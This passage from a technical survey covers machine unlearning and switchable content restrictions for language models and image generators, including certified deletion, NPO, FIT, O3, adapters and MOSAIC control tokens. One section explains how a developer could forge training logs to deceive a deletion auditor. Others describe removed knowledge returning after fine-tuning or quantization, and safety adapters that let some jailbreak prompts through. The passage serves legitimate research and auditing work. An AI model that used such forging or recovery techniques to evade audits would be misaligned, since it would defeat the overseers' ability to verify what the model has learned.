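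An (ε, δ) guarantee also becomes harder to maintain over a long sequence of deletions. The updated model is usually compared with one retrained without any of the records deleted so far. With every request, the data for that retrained model differs more from the original training data, so the developer needs more noise or more computation each time. *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (Benarroch, Atif and Cappé, October 2026) proposes comparing each new release with the model that the same history would have produced if the records now being deleted had never been there. Earlier deletions stay in that history as they happened.

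Their method, CoSU, responds to each deletion request by training the model for a fixed number of further steps on the remaining data and adding random noise to the weights. The training moves the model towards what the remaining data support, and the noise hides any remaining influence of the deleted group. Benarroch and colleagues prove that, as requests accumulate, the noise needed stays below a fixed limit and their bound on the model's extra error levels off.

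CoSU was tested on a classifier of handwritten digits from 2,480 writers, with ε = 0.5. Each of 100 requests deleted all of one writer's images. The classifier started at 88.4% accuracy and averaged 87.4% with 51 steps per request, or 81.0% with 5. Full retraining took 200 steps per request and ended at 88.3%. When requests deleted single images instead, CoSU needed 5 steps per request, while an older method needed about 340 to reach about the same accuracy.

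The guarantee rests on six assumptions:

| Assumption | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Requests do not depend on the released models | The comparison is no longer well defined, and later updates may undo an earlier guarantee |
| Requests do not depend on each other | Separate guarantees can understate what an attacker learns about a person |
| The developer withdraws each old release | Comparing the old and new models can reveal the deleted data |
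| The developer keeps no hidden state, such as checkpoints that reflect deleted records | Later updates can leak those records |
| The procedure uses only public facts about requests, such as their number and size | The comparison model may itself depend on the deleted data |
| The training objective is smooth and strongly convex, roughly a bowl with one lowest point | The proof does not apply |

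Benarroch and colleagues tested dependent deletion requests by splitting one person's records into eight requests and certifying each separately, as if eight unrelated people had made them. An attacker's ability to tell whether the person's data had ever been in the training set then reached about three times the certified limit. This was a worst case in which the person's data consisted of 16 copies of one mislabelled image. For an ordinary writer's data, the attack stayed within the limit. The remedy is to merge dependent requests or certify them jointly, which requires the developer to know that they are related.

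The other assumptions are at least as restrictive for a content boundary that changes. Deep neural networks are not strongly convex, and the digit classifier avoided this problem by training only a simple final stage on top of a frozen network. A developer who has published its weights for download can't withdraw them. The ban on hidden checkpoints also rules out the saved copy that developers often need to reverse a change.

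### Why weights cannot prove deletion

Suppose Brindle's developer says it has removed the drawings' influence and gives the studio's auditor the new weights. Thudi, Jia and colleagues argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) that the auditor can't confirm this from the weights alone.

The argument starts from how training adjusts the weights. At each step, the training program takes a small group of examples, called a minibatch, calculates an adjustment for each example, and applies the average. Different minibatches can have almost the same average. Training can therefore reach the same weights with or without a particular drawing, so no one can tell from the weights alone whether the developer used it.

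A log of the training run also can't show whether the model was trained on the drawing. An auditor could check the log by repeating each step and comparing the results, allowing a small tolerance because different hardware rounds numbers differently. But a dishonest developer could take the genuine log, find every step that used the drawing, and substitute a minibatch without it that has nearly the same effect. The altered log would then describe a way of reaching the same weights without the drawing. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. They tried it on individual steps in the training of a small digit classifier by generating many random minibatches and keeping the best match. With minibatches of 1,000 images, the mismatch was about one millionth.

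Later work suggests that forged logs are easier to catch than this implies. In *The Measure of Deception*, Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) prove for a range of models that the data points able to closely imitate a given adjustment become vanishingly rare as the tolerance shrinks. A forger would therefore need unusual data, which statistical tests might detect. They also cite work by Suliman and colleagues, who found that forged minibatches typically cause larger errors than the ordinary randomness of training does. Catching a forger therefore depends heavily on how small a tolerance the auditor can insist on, given that results vary between machines. These findings help an auditor who has the log and the data, but they don't make the weights sufficient on their own.

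Thudi and colleagues argue that an auditor needs a deletion procedure that would remove the data's influence if followed, and evidence that the developer followed it. For that evidence, they suggest verifiable computation, which uses cryptography to show that a particular program ran on particular data. The auditor would also need records of where the data came from, because a developer could run the approved program on forged data. Such checks would probably cost too much for ordinary users, but a regulator could carry them out on their behalf. *zkUnlearner* (2025) develops the idea with zero-knowledge proofs, which can confirm a computation without revealing the private data behind it, but leaves approximate unlearning for future work.

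Brindle's developer can make the auditor's job easier by training only an adapter on the drawings. If the base model's weights are identical to a copy that the auditor received before the studio handed over the drawings, the handover can't have affected them. The auditor still has to establish that the adapter and its copies have been deleted.

### Loosened rules and behaviour with many sources

Most theories of deletion cover only the removal of records. Gupta and colleagues also allow additions, and under their definition a developer can put a record back by retraining the shards to which it is added. The result is equivalent to a model trained with the record, but loosening a rule usually requires more than that. Restoring some drawings to the training data doesn't guarantee that the model will draw Brindle well, or that it will follow the licence's limits on who may get the pictures and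 what they may show. No definition of deletion describes such limits, or the line between permitted and illegal sexual content that OpenAI's engineers struggled to draw.

Restoring a record also requires a copy of it. A licensor can send its drawings again, but a developer that has erased someone's personal data at their request should not have kept a copy.

The definitions are also unhelpful when many sources could have taught the same behaviour. Xu and colleagues note that a request to remove a fact or an ability from a language model may not correspond to any known set of training records, and that a convenient forget set can omit some records that contributed. Without a forget set, there is no retrained model to compare with. Even when one owner's files are all known and exact unlearning succeeds in removing them, the retrained model may still learn the behaviour from other files, as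 CommonCanvas did with Mickey Mouse.

A developer also cannot always trace a behaviour back to the records responsible. Thudi and colleagues also argue that if different minibatches can produce the same adjustment, attributing a behaviour to particular examples requires further assumptions about how the training ran. If the goal concerns outputs, such as stopping pictures of Brindle, the developer would do better to test the outputs directly.

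### The cost of repeated changes

Cost can be compared across all five approaches, whatever the removal target, with one formula:

total cost = set-up cost + (number of changes × cost per change) + (number of requests × added cost per request).

Requests here are users' requests for output, not requests for deletion. The approaches differ in where the money goes:

| Approach | Set-up | Each change | Each user request |
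|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Data and tests for the first change | A training run and new tests | Usually nothing extra, but S models to run under SISA |
| Adapters | Software to load and switch them | Training, attaching or removing an adapter, and tests | A little computation, and more if a detector chooses the adapter |
| Activation steering | Tools to find and apply directions | A new direction or strength, and tests | A small calculation while the model runs |
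| System-level filter | Building or training the filter | Editing a policy or retraining a classifier, and tests | At least one check |
| Spec-conditioned training | Training the model to obey written rules | Editing the text, and tests | Processing the rule text |

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer changes its rules 12 times in a year. Each change costs $50,000 by fine-tuning, or $1,000 by editing the rule text that a filter reads. The filter adds $0.0002 to the cost of each request, fine-tuning adds nothing, and the set-up costs are equal. Over the year, the changes cost $600,000 by fine-tuning and $12,000 by editing, a difference of $588,000. The filter is therefore cheaper unless the developer handles more than 2.94 billion requests that year ($588,000 ÷ $0.0002), or about 8 million a day.

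Each rule change adds 245 million requests to the break-even point, so a developer that changes its rules only once a year would break even at about 670,000 requests a day. If the filter cost a hundred times as much per request, the 12 changes would justify it only up to 29.4 million requests a year. The decision times that Song and colleagues measured suggest that filters' prices could realistically differ this much. If the original filter cost $200,000 more to build than the fine-tuning pipeline, the break-even point for 12 changes would fall to 1.94 billion requests.

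The comparison is fair only between approaches that meet the same removal target. If a contract requires the developer to remove the influence of some drawings from the main weights, the developer still has to pay for retraining, even if a filter would be cheaper. The formula leaves out the cost of mistakes, such as lost customers after over-refusal or a lawsuit over a prohibited picture that the system missed. It also assumes that the twelfth change costs as much as the first, which may be wrong for fine-tuning if each run damages the model a little and the developer has to repair it.

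## Experiments that rewrite the weights at each change

Repeated fine-tuning damages a model cumulatively. With the simplest methods, a language model can become useless within a few dozen removal requests, and an image generator within a dozen. Researchers who test long sequences of requests nearly always use approximate unlearning, because SISA and the methods with formal guarantees don't scale to models of this size.

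### Gradient ascent and NPO

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make the training examples more probable. Gradient ascent does the reverse for the forget set. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the original answer in a forget-set example. The developer then trains the model to minimise

L_GA = average of log p over the forget set.

The logarithm keeps falling as p approaches zero, so the training has no natural stopping point. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows with a simple classifier that an example the model has already forgotten still changes the weights by about as much as before. In the researchers' tests on a language model, performance on other tasks quickly dropped to zero and the answers turned to gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse. The model briefly became more like one retrained without the forget set, then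 less like it, since a retrained model would still write sensible sentences.

Zhang and colleagues' alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), treats each forget-set example as an answer that somebody has rejected. If p₀ is the probability that the original model gave to the same answer, the loss is

L_NPO = (2/β) × average of log(1 + (p/p₀)^β).

This loss can't fall below zero. Differentiating it gives the same push as gradient ascent, multiplied for each example by

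w = 2(p/p₀)^β / (1 + (p/p₀)^β).

At the start, p equals p₀, so w is 1 and the two methods make the same update. With β = 1, w falls to about 0.18 when the answer is a tenth as likely as before, and to about 0.02 when it is a hundredth as likely. Training therefore slows as the model forgets. As β shrinks towards zero, w stays near 1 and NPO approaches gradient ascent.

Neither loss includes anything about the rest of the model's abilities. A model that answered "I don't know" to every question would do well on both. Developers therefore usually add a retain-set term:

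total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss.

The retain loss can be the ordinary training loss on the retain set, or a penalty, usually written KL, for moving away from the original model's predictions on that set. A larger λ protects more of what the model should keep but removes less of what it should forget. With a retain term, NPO gave reasonable results on TOFU, a set of questions about 200 fictitious authors, even when removing half of the data, while earlier methods struggled to remove a tenth. But Zhang and colleagues removed the data all at once, and a developer whose rules keep changing has to start each new removal from an already altered model.

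### Why the damage adds up

Overlapping requests are part of the problem. Suppose ten people ask a chatbot's developer to remove their home addresses. Each request contains a different name, but all contain words such as "lives" and "Street", and each removal makes the model a little less likely to produce those words. Once their probability is close to zero, the model can't use them properly in other contexts.

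A new removal may also push an earlier one further than necessary, or partly undo it. The experiments in *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) suggest that later removals can restore some of the weights that earlier ones changed, and so bring back information the model had forgotten.

The third explanation is drift, meaning that the weights move further from their original values with every run. The clearest evidence comes from image generators. In *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025, accepted at ICLR 2026), Lee, Mai and colleagues started with a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion that could reliably draw 60 artistic styles and 20 kinds of object. They removed 12 styles one at a time and, in a separate sequence, 12 objects. The first removal worked well. After a few more, the generator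 began to lose styles and objects it was meant to keep, and after 12 it produced no meaningful pictures.

Lee and colleagues also tried returning to the original weights at each request and removing every concept requested so far in a single run. This preserved the model's other abilities much better than sequential removal. The distance from the original weights stayed nearly constant, but in the sequential runs it grew much larger. The sequential model still drifted substantially further when both approaches used 2,100 training steps in total for six concepts, so extra training steps don't explain the difference.

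They also derive a limit on the damage. If d is the distance from the original weights, the change in the loss on retained concepts is at most about

G × d + ½ × H × d²,

where G measures the slope of that loss at the original weights and H its curvature. The formula is only a ceiling. A small d keeps the damage small, but a large d merely permits more of it. The better evidence that drift matters is that several ways of restraining it also improved retention. The best overall was to remove each concept separately from the original model and then merge the results.

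Restraining drift protected distant concepts better than close ones. A generator that had lost some styles could still draw cats, but it had trouble with other styles. The more a style resembled a removed one, the worse the results were. For Brindle's developer, the pictures most at risk are other cartoon badgers. Lee and colleagues reduced this problem by using a language model to find similar concepts, then removing the part of each update that would change them.

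Researchers working on text broadly agree about the cause. In *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024) also blame uncontrolled changes in the weights. Others put more emphasis on conflicts between updates. The two accounts are compatible, since drift concerns how far the weights have moved in total and conflict concerns the direction of each move, but they lead to different remedies.

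### FIT and a sequence of 300 requests

In *FIT to Forget*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) ran a far longer sequence of requests than earlier work, which typically used ten or fewer. To know exactly what each model had learned, they had GPT-4o invent the 600 texts that make up their PCH benchmark. A third are personal records, a third imitate copyrighted papers and code, and a third are harmful texts, such as rumours and hate speech, that contain no usable instructions. One record gives Liam Hawthorne's address as 7928 Everglow St. and is paired with a question about what street he lives on.

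The researchers fine-tuned five open-weight models, with 6 to 14 billion parameters, on all 600 texts. They then removed 300 of the texts, one per request. They also fine-tuned a second copy of each model on only the other 300 texts. This "retain model" stood in for a model retrained without the removed texts.

PCH has two scores, and both combine the same three measures: the probability of the right answer, the overlap between the model's answer and the right one, and the share of tokens (words or parts of words) that the model predicts correctly. Multiplying the three and taking the cube root gives F for the model on the forget set, and FQ for the retain model on the same set. Then

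Forget Degree = max(0, 1 − |F/FQ − 1|).

Retain Utility applies the same formula to the retain set. Both scores reach 1 when the model matches the retain model. If the retain model's result on the forget set is 0.20, a model with 0.24 has a Forget Degree of 0.8, and so does a model with 0.16, which has forgotten too much. A model that gets everything wrong scores 0, although in one sense it has forgotten perfectly. The researchers interpolated the retain model's results partway through the sequence, so comparisons between methods are more reliable than the absolute scores.

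With plain gradient ascent, Llama-3-8B collapsed on both sets within about 25 requests. Qwen3-14B lasted longer. It still had a Forget Degree of 0.62 and a Retain Utility of 0.68 after 60 requests, but reached zero by 180.

FIT processes each request in three steps:

1. **Filtering.** It cuts the request into chunks and compares their meaning with earlier requests. If a chunk is very similar to an old one, FIT checks how much the model's loss on the request changes without it, and drops the chunk only if the change is small. Otherwise an earlier "My name is Alice" might cause it to skip "My name is Bob".
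2. **Choice of algorithm.** It measures how strongly the model's loss reacts to small changes in the request's internal representation. For a weak reaction it trains the model on random wrong answers, which is aggressive. For a medium one it uses NPO, and for a strong one NPO with a KL retain term.
3. **Choice of layers.** It switches off each layer in turn, ranks the layers by how much this changes the loss, and updates only the top quarter.

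The main rivals are ALKN and O3. ALKN, by Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, restricts each request to selected weights and adjusts the strength of removal according to how the requests relate to one another. O3 puts the removals in an adapter. Each cell below gives Forget Degree, then Retain Utility:

| Method | Llama-3-8B, 60 requests | Llama-3-8B, 300 requests | Qwen3-14B, 60 requests | Qwen3-14B, 300 requests |
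|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.62 / 0.68 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| NPO | 0.25 / 0.28 | 0.12 / 0.09 | 0.69 / 0.75 | 0.48 / 0.40 |
| NPO with KL term | 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.59 / 0.60 | 0.69 / 0.74 | 0.69 / 0.60 |
| ALKN | 0.84 / 0.80 | 0.60 / 0.62 | 0.84 / 0.80 | 0.74 / 0.71 |
| O3 | 0.93 / 0.90 | 0.64 / 0.63 | 0.87 / 0.91 | 0.86 / 0.75 |
| FIT | 0.90 / 0.88 | 0.73 / 0.71 | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.89 / 0.78 |

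On Llama-3-8B, O3 was slightly ahead of FIT after 60 requests, and FIT did better only in the longer run. On Qwen3-14B, the gap between them at 300 requests was within the reported margins of error. FIT needed about 42 gigabytes of GPU memory on a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 141 for ALKN and 22 for O3.

FIT preserved general ability well on Llama-3-8B, scoring 65.6% on the general-knowledge test MMLU after 300 requests, compared with 66.0% for the retain model. On Qwen3-14B, however, FIT scored 74.3% on school mathematics problems, compared with 84.8% for the retain model, even though none of the requests had asked the model to forget arithmetic.

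Most of FIT's stability seems to come from the step that chooses the algorithm. Without that step, Llama-3-8B finished with a Forget Degree of 0.14 and a Retain Utility of 0.07, compared with 0.66 and 0.63 without the filter. The filter also has a drawback for erasure requests. It compares each new request with a stored history of earlier ones, so a developer that had promised to erase someone's address would have to justify keeping a record of it.

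The largest doubt is whether these results extend to knowledge learned in pretraining. The models had learned the PCH texts by fine-tuning shortly before the test, and each fact appeared in one short invented text. Knowledge that a model picked up from thousands of web pages may be much harder to remove cleanly.

### Projecting updates and subtracting books

Orthogonal projection deals with conflicts between updates directly. *Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Continual LLM Unlearning* introduces ONPO, which adds a projection step to NPO. The developer saves the main directions in which earlier requests pushed the weights, as the columns of a matrix V. If g is the update for a new request, the developer applies

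g − V Vᵀ g

instead, which is g without the part that lies along those directions. For small steps, this leaves the earlier removals roughly as they were. On TOFU, ONPO struck a better balance between forgetting and general performance than gradient ascent or NPO.

Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026) tested a related method, COP, in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*. COP saves the directions of the signals that enter each layer when the model processes the earlier forget sets, which takes much less memory than saving the updates. The researchers removed ten of TOFU's fictitious authors from a 3-billion-parameter model in five requests. After five rounds of NPO, the model's utility score had fallen from 0.667 to 0.456 without COP and to 0.571 with it. Part of COP's advantage came from weaker forgetting, since the overlap between the model's answers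 and the removed ones was 0.33 with COP and 0.21 without.

Belieni and colleagues also removed what the model had learned in pretraining about 20 real people, which partly answers the doubt about FIT's invented targets. NPO with COP ended with the same utility as plain NPO (about 0.60) and less overlap with the removed answers (0.04 against 0.12). The test was small, with five requests and one run per method.

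ALKN and O3 did badly in these experiments. On the fictitious authors, ALKN's utility fell to 0.04 after five requests, while O3 kept its utility but forgot little. Yet both were still working after 300 requests in the FIT experiments, probably in part because the two studies define "request" differently. Each request in Belieni and colleagues' study contained 40 question-and-answer pairs, so five requests covered 200 pairs, while each FIT request covered one text. The models and settings also differed, and each team ran the competing methods itself. A developer therefore can't judge from a count of requests how many rule changes a model can take.

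Projection can also run out of directions. Each request reserves up to 256 directions per layer, and later updates must avoid them all. In a layer with 2,048 input directions, eight requests that each reserved 256 would leave none for a ninth. The developer can reserve fewer directions per request, but that gives earlier removals less protection.

Dou and colleagues took a different approach to copyrighted text, and removed one book at a time. They first fine-tune the model further on the book, with some of its passages deliberately mismatched, and change only the weights most relevant to it. The difference between the new weights and the old is called a task vector. Subtracting it from the old weights moves the model away from the book:

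new weights = old weights − (fine-tuned weights − old weights).

Dou and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on books from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly public-domain texts, and then removed the books one at a time. They removed ten from Llama and six from Mistral, where they stopped because many of the competing methods had collapsed by then. To test for copying, they gave the model 100 tokens of a passage and compared its continuation with the next 100. Their method balanced removing the books against preserving the model's other abilities better than gradient ascent or NPO did. System prompts that told the model not to reproduce copyrighted text did not reduce the risk of copying. The test measures only copied wording, so a model could pass it and still write a new Sherlock Holmes story.

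### Recovery after further training or compression

Removed material often comes back. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) reports that fine-tuning on text only loosely related to the material can restore it, and *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes the same effect with harmless data. Such data should not teach the material to a model that had never learned it, so these results suggest that the removal left much of the knowledge in place.

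Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, tested this after sequences of 100 requests. Gradient ascent with a low learning rate (small adjustments at each step) cut a 6-billion-parameter model's accuracy on removed texts from 78.9% to 9.1%, and on retained texts from 65.5% to 6.2%. A brief fine-tuning run on the removed texts then brought the two figures back to 80.0% and 65.0%. Relearning from scratch might explain the recovery on the removed texts, but it is unlikely to explain the recovery on the retained texts, which were not in that run. When gradient ascent used a learning rate six times as high, the same fine-tuning recovered only about 2% on either set, because the model had lost its knowledge of both.

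They found one apparent exception, a method that changes only the most influential weights. It cut accuracy to 37.8% on the removed texts and 55.9% on the retained ones. Fine-tuning on some of the retained texts raised accuracy on the removed texts only to 46.9%, but this was a weaker test because the researchers left the removed texts out of the fine-tuning.

Compressing a model by quantization can have a similar effect, because the rounding can erase an edit that moved the weights only slightly. Limiting drift from the original weights protects the model's other abilities but makes the removed material easier to recover. On Llama-3-8B, FIT had the highest Forget Degree of the methods tested after rounding to four bits, and after fine-tuning on a mixture of retained and unrelated data. These tests also left out the removed texts, on the grounds that an attacker wouldn't realistically have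 them. That assumption is reasonable for a private address but not for a famous cartoon character, whose pictures anyone can collect.

An outsider needs the weights, or permission to fine-tune the model, to recover removed content in these ways. The developer can restore it by accident with a routine update, so it would have to retest every earlier removal after each later round of training or compression. In their survey, Xu and colleagues judge that there isn't enough evidence to show that removals last through later updates. For image generators, Lee and colleagues leave recovery over a sequence of removals to future work.

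### Restoring material when a rule loosens

A search found no experiments that removed material and later restored it because a rule had loosened. The projection methods are designed to prevent restoration. COP applies its projection to the retain term as well, so that repairs to the model don't bring back removed content. A developer who wanted some of that content back would have to relax this protection.

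The recovery tests by Xu, Yue and colleagues come closest. They suggest that a developer could restore material fairly easily after mild removals if it still had the data. But the tests restored all 100 removals together, whereas a developer usually wants to restore one and leave the other 99 alone. *RESTOR* (2024) examines the related question of whether removing bad training data brings back the correct facts a model knew before. Gradient ascent largely failed to do this, and preference-based methods did better, especially for facts the model had originally been confident about. However, the restoration in that study undoes corruption and doesn't involve a rule change.

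### Captain Brindle and the old checkpoints

Suppose the developer has to remove twelve characters over a year, including Brindle. If it removes them one after another with an ordinary method, Lee and colleagues' results suggest that the generator may be unusable by the end. Retraining from scratch, as Suno did, avoids the drift, but Lee and colleagues cite an estimate of 150,000 GPU-hours for Stable Diffusion v2.

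The developer could instead keep the original checkpoint and a list of the prohibited characters. Whenever the list changes, it goes back to that checkpoint and removes everything on the list in one run. If the compute for a run is proportional to the length of the list, twelve additions take as much compute as 1 + 2 + ... + 12 = 78 single removals, instead of 12. The developer must also repeat any other training done since the checkpoint. But it can loosen the rule by leaving Brindle off the list and removing the other eleven again.

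The licence allows the pictures only for subscribers, so the developer could run two versions of the generator, removing all twelve characters from the public version and only eleven from the subscribers' version. It would then fine-tune the subscribers' version on the studio's 200 drawings. Preventing it from drawing Brindle with alcohol or weapons would need further training or a filter. None of these experiments tested allowing a character while restricting what it can be shown with.

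When the licence ends, the developer can delete the subscribers' version and its checkpoints and move everyone to the public version. The drawings never affected the public version's weights, so it has nothing to unlearn. With a single shared model, the developer would have to go back to a checkpoint from before the drawings arrived or rely on approximate unlearning. Given the recovery experiments, the studio would have good reason not to accept approximate unlearning as proof that the drawings are gone. The developer can keep the original checkpoint, since the contract covers only the drawings, not the data used to train the original model.

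## Experiments with adapters and removable modules

An adapter leaves the original weights unchanged, so a developer can replace it many times without the base model drifting. Detaching an adapter that suppresses some content brings that content back, while detaching one that holds the content removes it. Researchers have tested both arrangements, which suit different removal targets.

### Low-rank adapters

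A layer in a neural network multiplies its input h by a matrix of weights, W. A low-rank adapter, usually called a LoRA, keeps W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes

(W + BA)h = Wh + BAh.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so together they add 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many as W contains. BA has the same shape as W but can change the layer's output in only 16 independent directions. A higher rank lets the adapter learn more but makes its file larger.

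When the developer detaches the adapter, the layer stops adding BAh and computes only Wh, with exactly the W it had before, however long the adapter was in use. The developer doesn't need an old checkpoint or further training.

In the same equation, W still contains everything the model knew, and BA only counteracts part of it. A suppressing adapter can therefore meet a target for what the model outputs, but not one for what it knows.

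### O3's shared adapter and separate detectors

O3, which stayed fairly stable over FIT's 300 requests, pairs a suppressing adapter with detectors that decide when to use it. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning*, a paper accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, train one adapter for all requests but a separate detector for each:

1. **Training the adapter.** For each new request, the developer trains the adapter further on the forget set, using random wrong answers or replies such as "I don't know" as the targets. If M is one of the adapter's two matrices, a penalty of 0.1 × ‖M_oldᵀ M_new‖² discourages it from reusing the directions that earlier requests relied on. The penalty is zero when the new directions are at right angles (orthogonal) to the old ones. No retain set is necessary.
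2. **Training a detector.** A small language model, RoBERTa, learns what the forget set looks like. The developer stores statistics that show how close any new input is to it.
3. **Answering a user.** Each input goes through every detector. The highest score becomes a weight w between 0 and 1, and the layers compute Wh + w × BAh. An unrelated question gets a w near 0 and therefore almost the original model.

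Gao and colleagues used their method, O3, to remove groups of TOFU's fictitious authors from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model in three requests. Accuracy on the removed questions fell from 85.3% to 15.5%, while accuracy on the remaining authors fell only from 85.8% to 84.9%. In a test with five requests, O3 finished at 17.0% on the removed questions and 85.2% on the remaining authors, compared with 54.2% and 75.2% for SOPO, a competing fine-tuning method. O3 was less effective at making a model forget how to sort customers' requests by purpose, and accuracy on the removed examples was still 40.6%.

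These results depend on the detectors. Gao and colleagues report each detector's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random input from the forget set above a random one from elsewhere. For the last group of fictitious authors, the AUROC was 99.2% when the other inputs were questions about world facts, but 93.0% when they were questions about other fictitious authors. As with retraining, permitted content is most at risk when it closely resembles the prohibited content.

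If a detector misses a prohibited question, the user gets the original model's answer at full quality. If it flags a permitted one, the user gets a refusal or a wrong answer. Weighting the adapter reduces the effect of these errors. When Gao and colleagues switched the adapter fully on or off instead, the model still answered 38.0% of the removed science questions correctly, compared with 9.3% for the weighted version. Detectors that rarely flag questions might also explain why O3 preserved the model's abilities but caused little forgetting in Belieni and colleagues' tests.

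An attack that swapped characters in the prompts barely affected the detectors, and accuracy on the removed authors rose only from 15.5% to 17.4%. But this is a mild attack compared with describing a fictional character without naming it. Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned the altered models on related science questions to see whether the removed knowledge would return. Accuracy on unseen questions from the removed subjects rose from 14.0% to 17.7% for O3 and from 27.9% to 58.2% for SOPO. O3's resistance is useful if outsiders can fine-tune the model but can't detach the adapter, which anyone with the files could do.

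The adapter takes up 39 megabytes and the detection model 1,450 megabytes, compared with 12,862 megabytes for the language model itself. Computation per input rose by 5.6% and will keep rising with the number of requests, because every input has to pass through every detector.

Because the requests share one adapter, the developer can't undo a single request by detaching the adapter. Deleting that request's detector should mostly undo it, since questions on the subject would then reach the base model almost unchanged unless another detector reacted to them. This is a guess, because Gao and colleagues tested only additions.

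### Safety adapters that reuse the model's own computation

A separate guard model has to process the whole conversation a second time. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (Krishna, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes small networks that avoid most of this work by using the base model's activations as it runs. The paper, from Apple, was accepted at ICLR in 2026.

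One kind of adapter classifies text as acceptable or not. On the hardest of four tasks, spotting invented claims in summaries, the best adapter design for the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.88. A separate guard model as large as Qwen had the same score, while a separate model about the size of the adapter scored only 0.61. The adapter added less than 1% to the computation, while the large guard model doubled it. With Mistral and Gemma as base models, the large guard models scored slightly higher than the adapters.

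Another kind of adapter changes the answer. At each step a language model gives every possible next token a score, and the system mixes the two sets of scores:

final scores = λ × base model's scores + (1 − λ) × adapter's scores.

At λ = 1 the adapter has no effect. In what Krishna and colleagues call targeted alignment, the classifying adapter chooses λ, so that ordinary prompts go to the base model alone. They tested this on Zephyr-7B, a model without explicit safety training:

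| Version of Zephyr-7B | Conversation (MT-Bench) | Knowledge (MMLU) | Harmful help (StrongREJECT, lower is safer) | Safe replies (JailbreakBench, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.07 | 51.20 | 0.58 | 15 |
| Fine-tuned for safety with LoRA | 6.37 | 45.99 | 0.04 | 66 |
| Small safety adapter with classifier | 6.89 | 48.69 | 0.04 | 74 |
| Retrained copy of the last two layers with classifier | 7.07 | 50.15 | 0.11 | 55 |

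The small adapter was at least as safe as ordinary fine-tuning, did less damage to the model's other abilities, and required under 2% more computation. But a quarter of its replies on JailbreakBench were unsafe. When the classifier misses a dangerous prompt, the reply comes from a base model that has learned very little about avoiding harmful output.

A developer can easily adjust λ, but it controls only how strongly the adapter acts. The classifier's weights determine which content counts as prohibited, so a new rule requires new labels and another training run, though only for a small network. Krishna and colleagues trained each classifier on one fixed set of labels, so their results don't show how well a revised classifier would work. Their adapters also read the signals of one particular base model, so a developer who replaced that model would need new adapters.

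### MOSAIC's control tokens

*MOSAIC* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) stores each prohibition in a few learned vectors that the system places in front of the user's prompt. These vectors, called control tokens, don't correspond to any words. For the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B, five tokens amount to 20,480 numbers. The base model stays frozen, and the developer activates or lifts a prohibition by including or omitting its tokens.

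Peng and colleagues created tokens for five topics that a service might keep from minors: addiction, alcohol, betting, horror and sex. They collected 500 requests on each topic that mainstream models answer by default, plus 500 unrelated requests. They trained the model to give a fixed refusal to requests on an active topic. On everything else, a KL penalty kept its answers close to those it would have given without the tokens.

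The results for Llama-3.1-8B show correct refusals, then over-refusals, as percentages:

| Method | One active topic | Four active topics |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions in the prompt | 76.7 / 10.2 | 44.5 / 13.9 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 99.4 / 7.3 | 98.9 / 6.1 |
| MOSAIC, five tokens per topic | 99.8 / 4.3 | 100.0 / 1.8 |

Written instructions became less reliable as the list of topics grew, but MOSAIC remained accurate. That accuracy depended on how the tokens were trained. When Peng and colleagues trained each topic's tokens separately and then combined them, correct refusals fell to around 50% with two active topics and 33% with three, the rates one would expect if one topic's tokens overrode the others.

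K topics can be combined in 2^K − 1 ways, or 31 for five topics. To avoid training on every combination equally, Peng and colleagues fixed the number of examples for each size of combination and divided them among the combinations of that size. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B on two topics and later added one or two more, leaving the old tokens unchanged. Correct refusals stayed above 99% and over-refusals below 3%.

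This is good evidence that developers can attach broad prohibitions to a small language model and detach them again, but weaker evidence that they can do so with rules that draw finer distinctions. Alcohol is an easy topic to recognise, while whether OpenAI's clause on licensed advice applies depends on who is building a tool for whom. MOSAIC's tokens also can only make a model refuse, so they can't get it to give a permitted version of an answer.

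### Modules that hold one owner's data

All three designs so far leave the prohibited knowledge in the base model. If an adapter holds that knowledge instead, and the base model never learned it, the developer can remove it by removing the adapter.

In *AdapterSwap*, Fleshman, Khan and colleagues (2024) divided a collection of web pages by site and trained a separate LoRA adapter on each of the 21 sites. For each query, the system excludes the adapters the user isn't allowed to use, and a retriever picks the most relevant of the rest. In their example, a cardiologist and a member of the finance office ask a hospital's model the same question about costs, but only the cardiologist's answer can draw on patient records.

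One experiment measured how well a model predicted the second half of a page from the first, using perplexity, a score that is 1 for perfect prediction and rises as prediction gets worse. With Llama-2-7B, perplexity was 2.4 when the system could use the page's adapter and 15.2 when it couldn't. Some of a site's pages were then deleted by retraining that site's adapter without them, which raised perplexity on those pages from 1.8 to 11.9. Retraining one adapter took as little as an eightieth of the work of retraining on the whole collection.

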